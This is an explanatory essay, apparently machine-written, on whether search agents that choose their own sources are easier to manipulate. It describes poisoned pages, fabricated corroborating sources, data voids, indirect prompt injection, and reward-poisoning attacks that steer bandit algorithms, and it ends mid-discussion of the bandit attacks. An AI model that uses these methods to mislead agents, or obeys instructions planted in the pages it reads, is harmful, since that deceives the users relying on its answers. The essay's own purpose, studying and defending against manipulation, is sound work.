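# Are agents that choose their own information sources harder or easier to manipulate?

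## What it means to choose sources, and to be manipulated

Many AI models now answer questions using web pages, which either someone else picks or the model finds by searching. Since anyone can publish a page, people who want a particular answer can try to manipulate the model in both cases. The question is whether the freedom to search makes a model harder or easier to manipulate. The same question applies to learning algorithms that pick their own data and to people who look things up for themselves.

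A shopper who wants a power bank could paste ten pages about power banks into a chat and ask the model which one to buy. The model would then be a *passive receiver*, an agent that draws conclusions from material someone else selected and cannot ask for more. It could still weigh the pages against each other and against what it learned in training. If the shopper instead told the same model to research power banks, it would be a *search agent*, an AI model that writes its own queries, chooses pages to read and decides when to answer.

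Suppose a seller has invented a brand of power bank and published a dozen glowing reviews of it. Each review is a *poisoned page*, meaning one that an attacker has written or altered to change what an agent concludes or does. The search agent can look the brand up and notice that no shop stocks it. But every extra search is another chance to land on the seller's pages, a risk that a passive receiver with ten good pages doesn't run. Which effect is larger depends on quantities that are easy to confuse.

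### How a search agent works

A search engine answers queries from an index of pages. It first collects candidates, either by matching keywords or by *vector retrieval*, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. A ranking model then sorts the candidates, and the engine returns only the top few. Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, used both methods together, followed by a reranker, and returned ten results per search. Their collection held 72,039 ordinary pages, so each search left out nearly all of them. A seller who wants to reach the model must first get a page ranked among the top results. *Generative engine optimization* (GEO) is the trade of writing web content so that AI systems retrieve, cite or recommend it. Much of this work involves no deception.

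The simplest way to connect a model to a search engine is *static retrieval*, in which the model receives pages from one search and must then answer. An earlier version of OpenAI's developer guide described a quick mode of this kind, in which the model forwards the user's query and relays the results without any planning. The model is still a passive receiver, but the search engine now picks the pages instead of the shopper.

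A search agent runs a loop instead:

1. The model reads the task and writes one or more queries.
2. The search engine returns a ranked list. In the formal description by Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, each entry carries an address, a title, a snippet (the short summary under the title) and, where available, the text of the page.
3. The model opens the entries that look useful, and their text joins everything else it has read so far.
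4. The model then searches again, opens something else, or stops and writes its answer.

Designs differ in the details. Bi and colleagues strictly separated searching from opening results, so a search showed their agents only titles, addresses and timestamps. *CORE* (2026) describes an agent that can also ask for more of the text around a snippet it has already seen. In *Rethinking Deep Research from the Perspective of Web Content Distribution Matching* (2026), the agent breaks the task into sub-questions, runs the loop on each, and merges the results. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Web search tool* gives one to three searches as typical for a single fact and ten or more for comparative research.

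Huo, Parry and colleagues (2026), in *A Sequential Decision Framework for Evaluating LLM-Guided Search*, reduce the search loop to two actions. The agent can *select*, which means reading the next unseen document in a ranking it already has, or *spawn*, which means creating a new ranking, for instance with a new query. Ordinary one-shot search spawns once and then selects down the list in order until the budget runs out. A search agent has more freedom because it can spawn again at any point and can use what it has read so far to shape the new query.

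### The four choices

The agent chooses what to ask, what to open, what to believe (meaning only what it relies on in its answer) and when to stop. Each choice gives the agent a chance to avoid manipulation, but is also something an attacker can try to influence.

The agent's query determines which ranking of results it sees, so the attacker has to guess the query in advance. Chen and colleagues model this guess as a cluster of queries, consisting of the obvious one for the task and the follow-ups an agent is likely to try. In their model, the attacker's pages appear in the results for these queries, and all results for other queries are clean. An unusual query can therefore help the agent avoid the attacker's pages. But if the agent searches for the invented brand by name, it may find only the seller's pages. This would be a *data void*, a search topic with so little reliable content that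 a few new pages can dominate the results.

An agent chooses which pages to open based on little evidence, a title and perhaps a snippet, and the page's author influences both. A model under static retrieval never makes this choice. If its single search returns full pages, it reads all of them, good and bad.

Deciding what to believe is the one job that a search agent shares with a passive receiver, but the search agent can also check what it reads. Checking helps less when the attacker has prepared *false corroboration*, meaning several sources that look independent but come from one attacker. The seller might put up a buying guide, a forum thread and a page of test results that all agree. An agent that finds all three has done more work but has no more independent evidence than if it had found only one.

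An agent that chooses its own sources also chooses when to stop searching. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) reports a research agent that barely used its freedom to search. It tended to settle on the first explanation that looked defensible and to write its report after one shallow pass. Agents can also search for too long. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) compared seven research agents and found that they may keep calling tools after they have reached the right answer.

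These agents don't have complete freedom to choose their sources, because the search engine ranks the results and the developer can restrict which sites they search. OpenAI's current guide shows how to limit searches to a list of approved sites, and its example limits a medical question to five health and drug-research sites. An agent restricted this way still writes its own queries, but someone else has done much of the selecting, so it is closer to a passive receiver.

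### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) sorts most accounts into three families: influence that bypasses reason, often because it is hidden; trickery; and pressure, which includes nagging and peer pressure. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) finds that possible definitions for AI depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm, with no consensus on how to combine them. Most of this literature is about machines manipulating people, but machines can be targets too. A definition quoted in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) already refers to changing "a human (or other agent)".

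Fake reviews fit the trickery family best. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Claudia Mills, who says that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones. A simpler definition is enough for comparing agents. Manipulation is deliberate influence on an agent towards an attacker's goal, through material that the attacker has made or picked to mislead. This definition requires intent from the attacker but no theory of the target's mind, so it applies to a shopper, a language model or a learning algorithm. It also doesn't require false statements. The encyclopedia notes that merely selecting which accurate information to present might be manipulative. A seller could do this by showing ten genuine positive reviews and holding back forty negative ones.

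Honest errors don't count as manipulation under this definition. A reviewer who gives a decent power bank a bad review because the test unit was faulty misleads readers without intending to. The distinction matters because an attacker can study the queries agents write and publish pages to match, which someone making an honest error doesn't do. A bad answer alone is not a sign of manipulation, so Chen and colleagues ran every task a second time without attack content to see what the agent would have answered anyway.

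Ordinary persuasion is harder to separate from manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) treats manipulation as the part of persuasion that deliberately subverts honesty, transparency and autonomy. Rational persuasion has open goals and succeeds only if the evidence survives scrutiny. For example, a manufacturer that publishes accurate test results under its own name is persuading. Much marketing falls in between, and the definition above does not resolve those cases. Bi and colleagues avoid the problem by inventing their 154 target brands (22 of them for power banks), so that no honest case for the products exists.

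*Indirect prompt injection* is a different kind of attack, in which the attacker plants instructions in content an agent reads, hoping the agent will obey them as if they came from its user. For example, the attacker might tell the model to recommend the power bank, instead of using a fake review to give it a false reason to like the product. Chen and colleagues point out that a model may refuse the instruction and still accept a fabricated fact from the same page.

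### What a fair comparison holds fixed

How safe a passive receiver is depends on who selects its material. If a careful testing organization selects the shopper's ten pages, the chance that one of them is the seller's work is close to zero, but if the seller selects them, at least one certainly is. The claim that passive models are safer, or less safe, is therefore meaningless unless we know who selects their material, since a very good or very bad selector can easily decide the comparison.

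A fair comparison uses the same model, the same pages and search engine, and the same attacker's budget for both agents, and varies only the freedom to search. If the model or the attacker's budget also changes, the result may reflect that change instead. Bi and colleagues ran a comparison of this kind on two of their models. One version of each model got a single search, received the contents of the top-ranked pages and had to answer. The other could search and open pages for up to ten rounds. Both versions had the same queries, prompts and 770 poisoned pages mixed into the collection. The match is imperfect, because the single-search version received whole pages while the searching version saw titles and chose which pages to open, but that difference is part of choosing sources.

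Chen and colleagues assume that the attacker already has content in the search rankings, and their system answers each agent's first search with a results list that includes attack content. Their attacker cannot alter the ranking algorithm, does not control real government sites or Wikipedia, and cannot see the agent's instructions or memory. This design is good for learning what agents do with bad evidence once they receive it, but it cannot show whether searching makes them more likely to receive it.

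### Splitting the risk into three parts

For the seller to succeed, three things have to happen. The agent has to meet the seller's content (*exposure*). It has to accept the claim provisionally, before it answers (*adoption*). And it has to fail to drop the claim again, so that the final answer recommends or asserts what the attacker wanted (*endorsement*). As probabilities:

P(endorsement) = P(exposure) × P(adoption, given exposure) × P(no correction, given adoption)

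Two common measures cover different parts of this product. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker achieves their goal, so it covers the whole product when that goal is endorsement. The *fooled rate* is the share of exposed cases that end in endorsement, which leaves out the first factor. An agent with a low fooled rate can still have a high attack success rate if it constantly runs into poisoned pages.

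Adoption, the middle step, is the hardest to observe. Bi and colleagues count it only when the agent writes something before its final answer that treats the fake brand as a candidate or accepts a claim about it. One of their ten models, GPT-5.6-sol, showed no such text, so no one could tell when it had adopted a claim and later rejected it. The fooled rate is more reliable because it depends only on the first and last steps.

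Some invented figures show how the parts trade off. Say each search has a 30% chance of exposing the agent to a poisoned page, and half of exposed agents go on to endorse the product. A model with one search then endorses it 0.30 × 0.50 = 15% of the time. Now let the model search five times, and treat the searches as independent. The chance of avoiding the seller's pages every time is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%, so exposure rises to 83%. If the fooled rate stayed at one half, the searching model would endorse the product in about 42% of cases, nearly three times as often as before. To come out safer than the single search, it needs a fooled rate below 0.15 / 0.83, or about 18%. (The fooled rates that Bi and colleagues measured lie on both sides of that line.)

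The threshold moves with how common the poison is. The same sum for other levels of exposure, still with five independent searches and a fooled rate of one half for the single search, gives:

| Chance of exposure per search | Endorsement with one search | Exposure over five searches | Fooled rate the searching agent must beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 10% | 10% |
| 10% | 5% | 41% | 12% |
| 30% | 15% | 83% | 18% |
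| 90% | 45% | almost 100% | 45% |

When poisoned pages are rare, an agent that searches five times is almost five times as likely to hit one as an agent that searches once. It then has to be almost five times better at handling what it finds to be no easier to manipulate. If the attacker has already filled a topic with poisoned pages, a single search would probably hit one, so more searches add little exposure, and even a modest ability to check pages outweighs it.

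The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the searches are independent. The agents in *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* found fewer new documents as they kept searching and returned more often to ones they had already seen, so five real searches may be equivalent to only two or three independent ones. If all five return the same pages, exposure stays at 30% and the searching agent only has to beat a threshold of 50%. The true threshold for this example would then lie between 18% and 50%.

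The calculation also treats exposure as a yes-or-no event, but an agent that searches five times may find three of the seller's pages, each in a different guise. It may also find three honest pages that never mention the brand. Either could change the fooled rate substantially, so the one-half from the single-search case does not carry over, and only an experiment can establish the new rate.

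## Theory: when asking and checking protect the receiver

The exposure calculation captures the downside of searching, which is more contact with poisoned pages. But searching also lets an agent follow up on what it has read. Two mathematical models, both older than search agents, measure this benefit exactly. In the *Rényi–Ulam game*, a player has to find a hidden object by questioning someone who sometimes lies. In *Bayesian persuasion*, someone with a stake in the decision chooses what evidence the decision maker will see, and in later versions the decision maker can also check for herself.

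### Twenty questions with a liar

The mathematician Stanisław Ulam asked how many yes-or-no questions it takes to find a number between 1 and a million if one of the answers may be a lie. If all the answers are honest, 20 questions are enough, because each one can halve the possibilities and 2 to the 20th power is slightly more than a million. Andrzej Pelc showed that it takes 25 if one answer may be a lie. *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie* (Osthus and Watkinson, 2007) gives a shorter solution to the game.

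One lie in a million-number game is therefore cheap to survive. The game gets harder when the liar's budget grows with the number of questions. Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, let the liar answer up to a fixed share of the questions falsely, and they require the questioner to identify the object with certainty. How large a share the questioner can tolerate depends on the rules:

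| Rules | Tolerable share of lies |
|---|---|
| The liar sees the whole list of questions before answering any | below 1/4 |
| The questioner hears each answer before choosing the next question | below 1/3 |
| As in the row above, and the lies may not exceed the share at any point in the game | below 1/2 |

Below the threshold, the number of questions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of possibilities. Above it, the liar wins no matter how many questions she answers, unless there are very few possibilities to begin with.

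A fixed list of questions resembles static retrieval, where nothing the model reads can change what it looks up. A questioner who adapts resembles a search agent. Moving from the top row to the middle one raises the tolerable share of lies from a quarter to a third, a real but narrow gain. If fewer than a quarter of the answers are lies, both questioners win and need a number of questions of the same order. The bottom row restricts the liar, who can no longer save up her lies and tell them all in a row at the end, but gives the questioner no extra freedom.

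### Why a fixed list fails

Suppose a questioner is trying to identify one of 1,024 possibilities, and a liar may answer up to 30% of the questions falsely. If the list of questions is fixed in advance, each possibility has its own string of true answers. The liar wins if her answers are compatible with two possibilities. Where the two strings differ, she can follow one string on half of the questions and the other string on the rest, so she lies on only half of those questions whichever possibility is true. The questioner can prevent this only if every two strings differ in more than twice as many places as she may lie, here more than about 60% of the list.

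Many strings cannot all be that different from each other. Each question splits the possibilities into a "yes" group and a "no" group, and distinguishes only pairs with one member in each. With six possibilities, the best split is three against three, which distinguishes 9 of the 15 pairs, or 60%. With seven, it is four against three, which distinguishes 12 of 21 pairs, or 57%. With many possibilities, the best share approaches one half, and halving that gives the lowest of the three thresholds, one quarter.

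So any fixed list of more than 28 questions can separate at most six possibilities at this rate of lying. For some lengths the limit is lower. With 210 questions and 63 lies, the strings must differ in at least 127 places, but five or six strings can all differ from one another in at most 60% of places, which is 126. The list can therefore separate no more than four possibilities. Coding theorists call this limit the Plotkin bound. It applies here because a game with a single batch of questions is equivalent to an error-correcting code (*Two-batch liar games on a general bounded channel*, 2009), which is a way of writing messages so that a reader can recover them after some of the symbols have changed.

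### How follow-up questions beat the liar

With adaptive questions, 210 are enough for all 1,024 possibilities. The strategy comes from Dhagat, Gács and Winkler (2004), in *On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar*. The questioner keeps a chain of trusted answers, each of which places the number in half of the previous interval. He then tries to extend the chain:

1. He asks whether the number is in the left half of the current interval. If the answer is yes, he trusts it and moves on to that half.
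2. If the answer is no, he asks about the right half. If that answer is yes, he trusts it and moves on.
3. If both answers are no, they contradict the earlier answer that put the number in this interval. He can't tell which of the three is false, so he discards all three and goes back one interval.
4. Once the interval has shrunk to a single number, he keeps asking about that number. A "no" cancels one earlier "yes", and he discards the pair.

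Suppose the number is 6, from a range of 0 to 7. The questioner asks whether it is in 0–3 and hears no, then asks about 4–7 and hears yes. He asks about 4–5, and the liar falsely says yes. He then asks about 4 and 5 separately and gets an honest no each time. So he discards all three answers, returns to 4–7, and asks about 4–5 again. The lie has used up three questions, but he believes the same things he did before it.

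In the larger game, every discarded set also contains at least one lie, so with 63 lies the liar can force at most 63 discards of three answers each, or 189 questions. That leaves 21 of the 210 questions. Each successful step takes at most two, so 21 are enough for the ten halvings that lead from 1,024 possibilities to one. With an honest answerer, ten questions would be enough. The last number cannot rest on a lie, because every confirmation of it would then be a lie too, and together with at least one lie in each discarded set, the total would exceed 63. In general, the strategy of Dhagat and colleagues needs (2 log₂ N + 1) / (1 − 3r) questions for N possibilities and a share r of lies. The 3 is there because one lie can waste three answers, and it makes the number of questions grow without limit as r approaches a third.

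Being able to adapt to earlier answers is not enough by itself. Dhagat and colleagues also studied a questioner who may ask only about single binary digits of the number, such as whether the fourth digit is a 1. By their formulas, 210 such questions with 63 lies can separate two possibilities if the list of questions is fixed in advance and four if the questioner adapts. He has no question that tests several earlier answers at once. Questions about intervals do that. A number outside 4–7 is also outside 4–5 and 6–7, so a lie about the large interval shows up when he asks about the smaller ones. Questions of the form "is it less than 500?" work too, although their bound for this example is 8,000 questions.

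### Unlimited lies

These results hold only if lying is limited. Dhagat and colleagues note that an adversary who can lie without limit can always make the search fail. Even being able to lie in half the answers is enough, because she can choose a decoy number and alternate between answering as if the true number were the secret and as if the decoy were. Both numbers then fit the answers equally well, whatever questions the searcher asks.

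For someone searching the web, what matters is the share of lies among the answers received, which can be very different from the share of poisoned pages overall. In the experiment by Bi and colleagues, poisoned pages made up about 1% of the collection. In a data void, however, nearly all the results are lies, and follow-up questions on the same topic bring back more of them. An agent can bring the share of lies back below the threshold only by asking about something the attacker has not covered, such as whether any shop stocks the invented brand. An attacker who can predict the follow-up questions can prepare for those too, as attacks on adaptive sampling do.

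The game is also easier for the questioner than the web, because he gets an answer to every question he can think of, and every answer is correct unless it is a deliberate lie. Web pages contain honest mistakes too, but these are easier to deal with than lies. If errors are random and independent, a questioner with a fixed list can repeat each question many times and trust the majority, as long as the error rate is below one half. Adaptive questions have an advantage at error rates between a quarter and a third only when someone chooses where to lie.

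### A prosecutor who never lies

In Bayesian persuasion, the sender never lies. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor and a judge who both initially believe that a defendant is guilty with probability 30%. The judge wants the correct verdict, while the prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The prosecutor chooses whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to order, but the law requires him to report the full results. The judge knows how he designed the investigation and why, and she updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

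The judge acquits everyone if the prosecutor investigates nothing, and convicts the guilty 30% if his investigation always reveals the truth. His best choice is an investigation that, out of 100 defendants, points to guilt for all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. When the result points to guilt, the judge thinks guilt and innocence equally likely, which is just enough for her to convict because the model breaks ties in the prosecutor's favour. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that only 30% are guilty.

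She reaches the correct verdict in 70 of 100 cases, convicting 30 guilty defendants and acquitting 40 innocent ones. She would have done equally well by ignoring the prosecutor and acquitting everyone. Although she reasons perfectly, she is a passive receiver, and the prosecutor gets all the benefit of the evidence.

Evidence can move the judge's belief in the defendant's guilt up or down, but her average belief across all possible results must equal her starting belief. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that this is the only constraint on the sender. If the judge convicts whenever her belief reaches some threshold t, the prosecutor should leave her either exactly at t or certain of innocence. Raising her belief above t gains him nothing, and he could have used any suspicion that remains about acquitted defendants to get more convictions. Because her starting belief is 0.3, the share of cases at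 t must satisfy share × t = 0.3. The highest conviction rate he can achieve is therefore 0.3 / t, which is 60% when the threshold is one half.

More complicated cases can be solved with a graph of the sender's expected payoff against the receiver's belief. The lowest concave curve that never falls below this graph is called the *concave closure*. Its height at the receiver's starting belief is the highest expected payoff the sender can get.

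### A judge who can buy the truth

Now suppose the judge can investigate for herself, which always reveals the truth. A correct verdict is worth 1 to her, and investigating reduces her payoff by 0.2. If she thinks the probability of guilt is μ, her expected payoff is μ from convicting, 1 − μ from acquitting, and 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 from investigating. So she investigates when μ is between 20% and 80%, and convicts without investigating only when μ is at least 80%.

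The prosecutor's payoff is zero for beliefs below 20%, because the judge acquits. Between 20% and 80% it equals the belief itself, μ, because she investigates and convicts only the guilty. From 80% upwards it is 1, because she convicts without investigating. The concave closure rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of zero to 1 at a belief of 80%, so at the starting belief of 30% its height is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375. The prosecutor's best investigation therefore leaves the judge either certain of innocence or 80% sure of guilt.

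Out of 1,000 defendants, she now convicts 375, of whom 300 are guilty and 75 innocent. Correct verdicts rise from 70% to 92.5%. She never investigates, because the prosecutor designs his evidence so that she never wants to. If he had offered no evidence, she would have investigated every case herself and ended up with a payoff of 0.8, so the threat of investigating helps her more than investigating would.

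The same calculation works for any cost c below one half. The judge convicts only from a belief of 1 − c upwards, and the conviction rate is 0.3 / (1 − c):

| Cost of learning the truth | Belief needed to convict | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| 0.4 | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| 0.2 | 80% | 37.5% | 92.5% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 33.3% | 96.7% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 31.6% | 98.4% |

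Matysková and Montes (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion With Costly Information Acquisition*, analyse a more flexible receiver, who can buy as much or as little information as she likes and pays in proportion to the uncertainty she removes. They prove that there is always an equilibrium in which she buys nothing, because the sender can tell her in advance, at no cost to himself, whatever she would have found out. They also show that the sender never gains when the receiver's information becomes cheaper. Cheaper information never hurts the receiver if there are two possible states and two actions, as in the courtroom, and the sender gains from persuasion.

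In experiments, how often an agent checks is therefore a poor measure of how much the ability to check protects it. The judge in this example investigates nobody, yet being able to investigate still removes three-quarters of the wrongful convictions. But this protection requires the prosecutor to know that she can investigate and to adjust his evidence accordingly. A seller who has already published a dozen fake reviews for everyone doesn't adjust them to each reader, so an agent facing those reviews has to actually check them to be protected.

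### When cheaper checking hurts

With more than two actions, a receiver can be worse off for having access to information. Matysková and Montes give an example with an adviser who is more cautious than the receiver. The state of the world is −1 or +1 with equal probability, and the receiver picks an action from −2 to +2. Once she knows the state, she wants to choose −2 or +2, while the adviser would prefer −1 or +1. Each player's loss is the squared distance between the chosen action and the one they want.

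A receiver who can buy information at a moderate price does worse than one who can't buy any, although a very low price is best for her. If she has no information of her own, the adviser leaves her 87.5% sure of the state, which makes her just willing to take the moderate action, and her expected loss is 2. If she can buy information, then at 87.5% she would buy more and take the extreme action, so he tells her less to keep her at the moderate one. Under the paper's formulas, her confidence falls to about 84% when the cost parameter is 15 and to about 79% when it is 6, and her expected loss rises to 2.25 and then 2.67. Just below 6, he can no longer keep her at the moderate action, so he reveals everything and her loss drops to zero.

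Making a check of limited accuracy cheaper can hurt the receiver, even when she has only two actions to choose from. Matysková and Montes show this for a buyer who can pay for a test of fixed precision, and their example carries over to the courtroom. Suppose the judge can pay for a test that is right 80% of the time. If the test costs 0.10, the prosecutor prefers to stop her from testing, which requires him to bring her belief in guilt to 70%, and her payoff is 0.87. If it costs 0.05, he would have to bring her belief to 75% to stop her. He does better with a weak case that leaves her 25% sure of guilt nine times out of ten, which is just enough for her to run the test. This helps him because the test wrongly points to guilt for one innocent defendant in five. Her payoff after the cost of testing is then 0.75, which is lower than when the test cost twice as much, but still above the 0.70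 she gets with no test at all.

The judge's difficulty is that she can't commit to demanding more. Bizzotto, Vigier and Rudiger (2020), in *Testing, Disclosure and Approval*, find the same pattern for certifiers who combine applicants' disclosures with their own tests. A certifier who can't commit to an amount of testing may receive less disclosure, so she may prefer to commit to a more expensive or less accurate test. *Optimal testing in disclosure games* (2024) studies a receiver whose choice of test the sender can observe. The most informative test is deterministic, but the best test for the receiver includes some randomness because it also encourages the sender to disclose.

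These losses all come from a sender who knows how the receiver checks and plans around those checks. The papers show that such losses are possible but give no reason to think they are common. Still, the examples disprove the claim that more access to information always makes a receiver safer.

### When the sender controls the check

The prosecutor's power in the original example depends on the assumption, which Kamenica and Gentzkow call key, that he cannot distort or conceal a result once he has it. If he could report whatever he liked, he would report guilt every time, the judge would ignore him, and nobody would be convicted. Similarly, the judge's own investigation protects her in the extended example only if the prosecutor does not control it.

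Suppose the prosecutor controls the laboratory that the judge hires, and she doesn't know it. He presents no evidence of his own. She believes there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, so she expects a payoff of 0.7 from acquitting and 0.8 from investigating. She therefore pays the laboratory, which reports guilt in every case. She convicts every defendant and is right 30% of the time, which leaves her with a payoff of 0.1 after the cost of the investigations. She would have had 0.7 if she had acquitted everyone without checking. Fabricated sources that look independent put an agent in the same position, because it finds them by trying to verify a claim.

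The prosecutor doesn't need much control over the laboratory to cancel the benefit. Suppose he controls it in one case out of five, and in those cases it always reports guilt. The judge knows this rate but not which cases are affected. If she investigates at belief μ and follows the report, she is wrong only when the defendant is innocent and the prosecutor controls the laboratory, so her payoff is 1 − 0.2(1 − μ) − 0.2. This is better than acquitting outright when μ is above one third, and better than convicting outright when μ is below three quarters.

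The prosecutor's best plan is now to clear one defendant in ten completely and leave the judge one-third sure that each of the others is guilty. She investigates those others, and the laboratory reports guilt for 47% of them, or 42% of all defendants. Her verdicts are correct 88% of the time, but paying for the investigations reduces her payoff to 0.88 − 0.18 = 0.70. That is what she got without a laboratory, and less than the 0.925 she got with an honest one. In this example, she loses the entire gain from the laboratory whenever the prosecutor controls between about 14% and 43% of investigations. At higher rates, he does better by making her confident enough to convict without the laboratory, which restores part of her gain. If he controls half the investigations, for instance, he has to raise her belief in guilt to 60%, and her payoff is 0.80. If he controls 60% or more, the laboratory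 is too unreliable to be worth hiring, and her payoff is again 0.70.

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* studies the general case where the sender sometimes controls the report. In its example, a central bank issues a report to a firm that is deciding how much to invest. With some probability the bank follows the official procedure, and otherwise it releases whatever message the country's leader wants. The firm sees the message but doesn't know how it was produced. If the bank always follows the procedure, the model is the same as Kamenica and Gentzkow's.

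### Rival senders

A receiver who can't check may still be protected by a rival of the sender who can. If the courtroom also has a defence lawyer who can order any investigation at no cost and must report the result honestly, the judge learns the truth and gets every verdict right. A judge who is 50% or 80% sure of guilt will convict, so the defence gains by revealing the full truth, which might bring an acquittal. The prosecutor gains from doing the same when the judge leans towards acquittal but has some doubt, since the truth might bring a conviction. One side therefore wants to reveal more until the judge is certain of guilt or innocence.

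This result depends on investigations being free. In *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) study senders who hold separate pieces of evidence, which they may conceal but not falsify. If disclosing and concealing are free, each sender discloses as much as he would on his own. If disclosing is costly, each discloses less when another sender is present. A sender with moderately favourable evidence pays to disclose it because silence would make the decision maker too pessimistic. He gains less from disclosing if someone else is likely to correct that pessimism anyway. Adding a second sender therefore gives the decision maker new evidence but makes the first sender disclose less, and she can end up worse off even if the two senders want opposite things.

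If concealing information, rather than disclosing it, carries a penalty, for instance because an auditor may later discover the concealment, the effect reverses and an additional sender always helps. Kartik and colleagues also list several earlier models in which competition helps the decision maker, so the harmful cases are exceptions to a fairly common result.

A receiver's limited attention can strengthen competition between senders. In *Competing to Persuade a Rationally Inattentive Agent* (2019), two senders compete for a receiver who must choose between them and for whom studying what they disclose takes effort. Full disclosure by both is an equilibrium. The receiver never uses all the information available about either sender, and if one holds something back, she can study his rival more closely, so withholding does little to limit what she learns. This reason for disclosing disappears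 if there is only one sender or if the receiver has unlimited attention.

The senders in these models are separate people with separate interests. A seller who runs both an enthusiastic review site and a supposedly critical one has no motive to use either to expose the other.

### Choosing a biased source on purpose

Work in political economy explains why a rational receiver who picks her own sources might seek out biased ones instead of trying to protect herself by avoiding them. Calvert (1985) showed, in a model where both the advice and the person's own knowledge are imperfect, that a rational decision maker should under certain conditions seek out advice that supports what she already believes. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, explains the logic with foreign policy advisers. An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser, such as the most hawkish person in the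 room advising against an attack, gives the leader a warning that a neutral adviser could not give.

Suppose a shopper is 70% sure that a power bank is good and has time to read one review. A fan site praises every good product and pans 85% of the bad ones. A critic pans every bad product and praises 85% of the good ones. If she follows the fan site, she makes the right choice with probability 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.85 = 95.5%. If she follows the critic, the probability is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.85 = 89.5%. Each reviewer misjudges 15% of one type of product, but the fan site makes its mistakes about bad products, which she already considers less likely. If she starts out 90% sure, the critic is useless to her, because a bad review would not change her mind.

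*Audi Alteram Partem* (Montanari and Nunnari, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for sources that report the truth when they know it and their favourite answer when they don't. The receiver should choose the source that favours what they already believe, unless the opposing source is sufficiently more reliable.

The best choice of source changes when a person can keep searching. *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* (Che and Mierendorff, 2018) gives a two-round example with the same 85% figure, in which each round slightly lowers the person's payoff. If she is 70% sure, she should now start with the source biased against her belief, because she no longer has to decide immediately after a weak negative signal. Between 73% and 93%, she should still choose the source biased toward her belief, and above 93% she should stop reading and act.

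In the full model, time is continuous and each source occasionally delivers conclusive evidence, called a breakthrough. A person who attends to the like-minded source is waiting for a breakthrough that would prove her current belief wrong. If none arrives, she grows more confident and eventually acts without proof, so she is quick but sometimes mistaken. A person who attends to the opposing source is waiting for proof that her current belief is right. If none arrives, she grows less confident until she divides her attention equally between the two sources, and she acts only once she has proof. She takes longer but makes no mistakes. This slower method is optimal only for people with moderate beliefs, and only when getting information takes little effort. Among people with stronger beliefs who still find some searching worthwhile, those who start out more certain are more likely to make a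 mistake.

A person can therefore choose her sources rationally and still remain wrong. In the model in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs* (Suen, 2004), advisers give only coarse advice, such as a recommendation for or against. People then prefer like-minded advisers, whose advice tends to reinforce what they already thought. If information is costly, the resulting bias can become permanent. An attacker who gives an agent a false first impression may not need to do anything more, because the agent's own choice of sources can preserve the error.

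Consulting fewer sources can also be rational. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, study a leader who can consult a politically aligned adviser, a better-informed but more biased one, or both. As the informed adviser becomes more biased, the leader may first drop the aligned adviser to keep the informed one truthful. The leader replaces the informed adviser only if the bias grows further. A leader who relies only on a biased adviser may therefore be getting the most honest advice available.

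In all these models, the person knows how each source is biased and allows for it when she updates her belief. An attacker can break Che and Mierendorff's model by secretly changing a source's bias. If he hides bad news about a power bank, a confident shopper who reads the fan site takes the lack of bad news as reassurance and buys. A shopper who insists on proof would keep searching without end, which wastes her time but doesn't lead her to buy. Forged proof is worse for both shoppers, because a breakthrough is conclusive in this model and one convincing fake test report is enough to end either search with the wrong answer.

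## Theory and experiments on learners that choose their own data

Unlike the shoppers in these models, learning algorithms usually have to find out from experience which options are worth sampling, and the data they have already collected determine what they sample next. An attacker who knows how an algorithm chooses can therefore influence both which data it collects and what it learns from them.

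### Steering a bandit

A *bandit* algorithm repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward of the option it picked. Websites use these algorithms to decide which news articles and advertisements to show. Trying a poor option wastes a round, but an option that did badly in a few tries may still be the best one.

UCB1, one of the best-known bandit algorithms, gives each option a score and picks the option with the highest. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (2015) gives the score as

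average reward so far + √(2 ln t / n)

where t is the number of the current round and n is how often the algorithm has tried that option. The square root is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks each time the algorithm tries the option and grows slowly while it tries others, so UCB1 never gives up on an option completely but returns to a bad one more and more rarely.

Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, studied an attacker who sees which option an algorithm picked and what it earned, and can change the reward before the algorithm sees it. The attacker wants the algorithm to pick a particular inferior option almost every time, while keeping the total change to the rewards small. An attacker who knows the true average rewards can do this easily by leaving the target option alone and, whenever the algorithm tries a better one, lowering the reward to just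 below the target's. The algorithm still works as designed, but the false rewards lead it to settle on the target. The number of times it tries other options grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and the attacker has to change rewards only on those tries. If he raised the target's rewards instead, he would have to change them in nearly every round.

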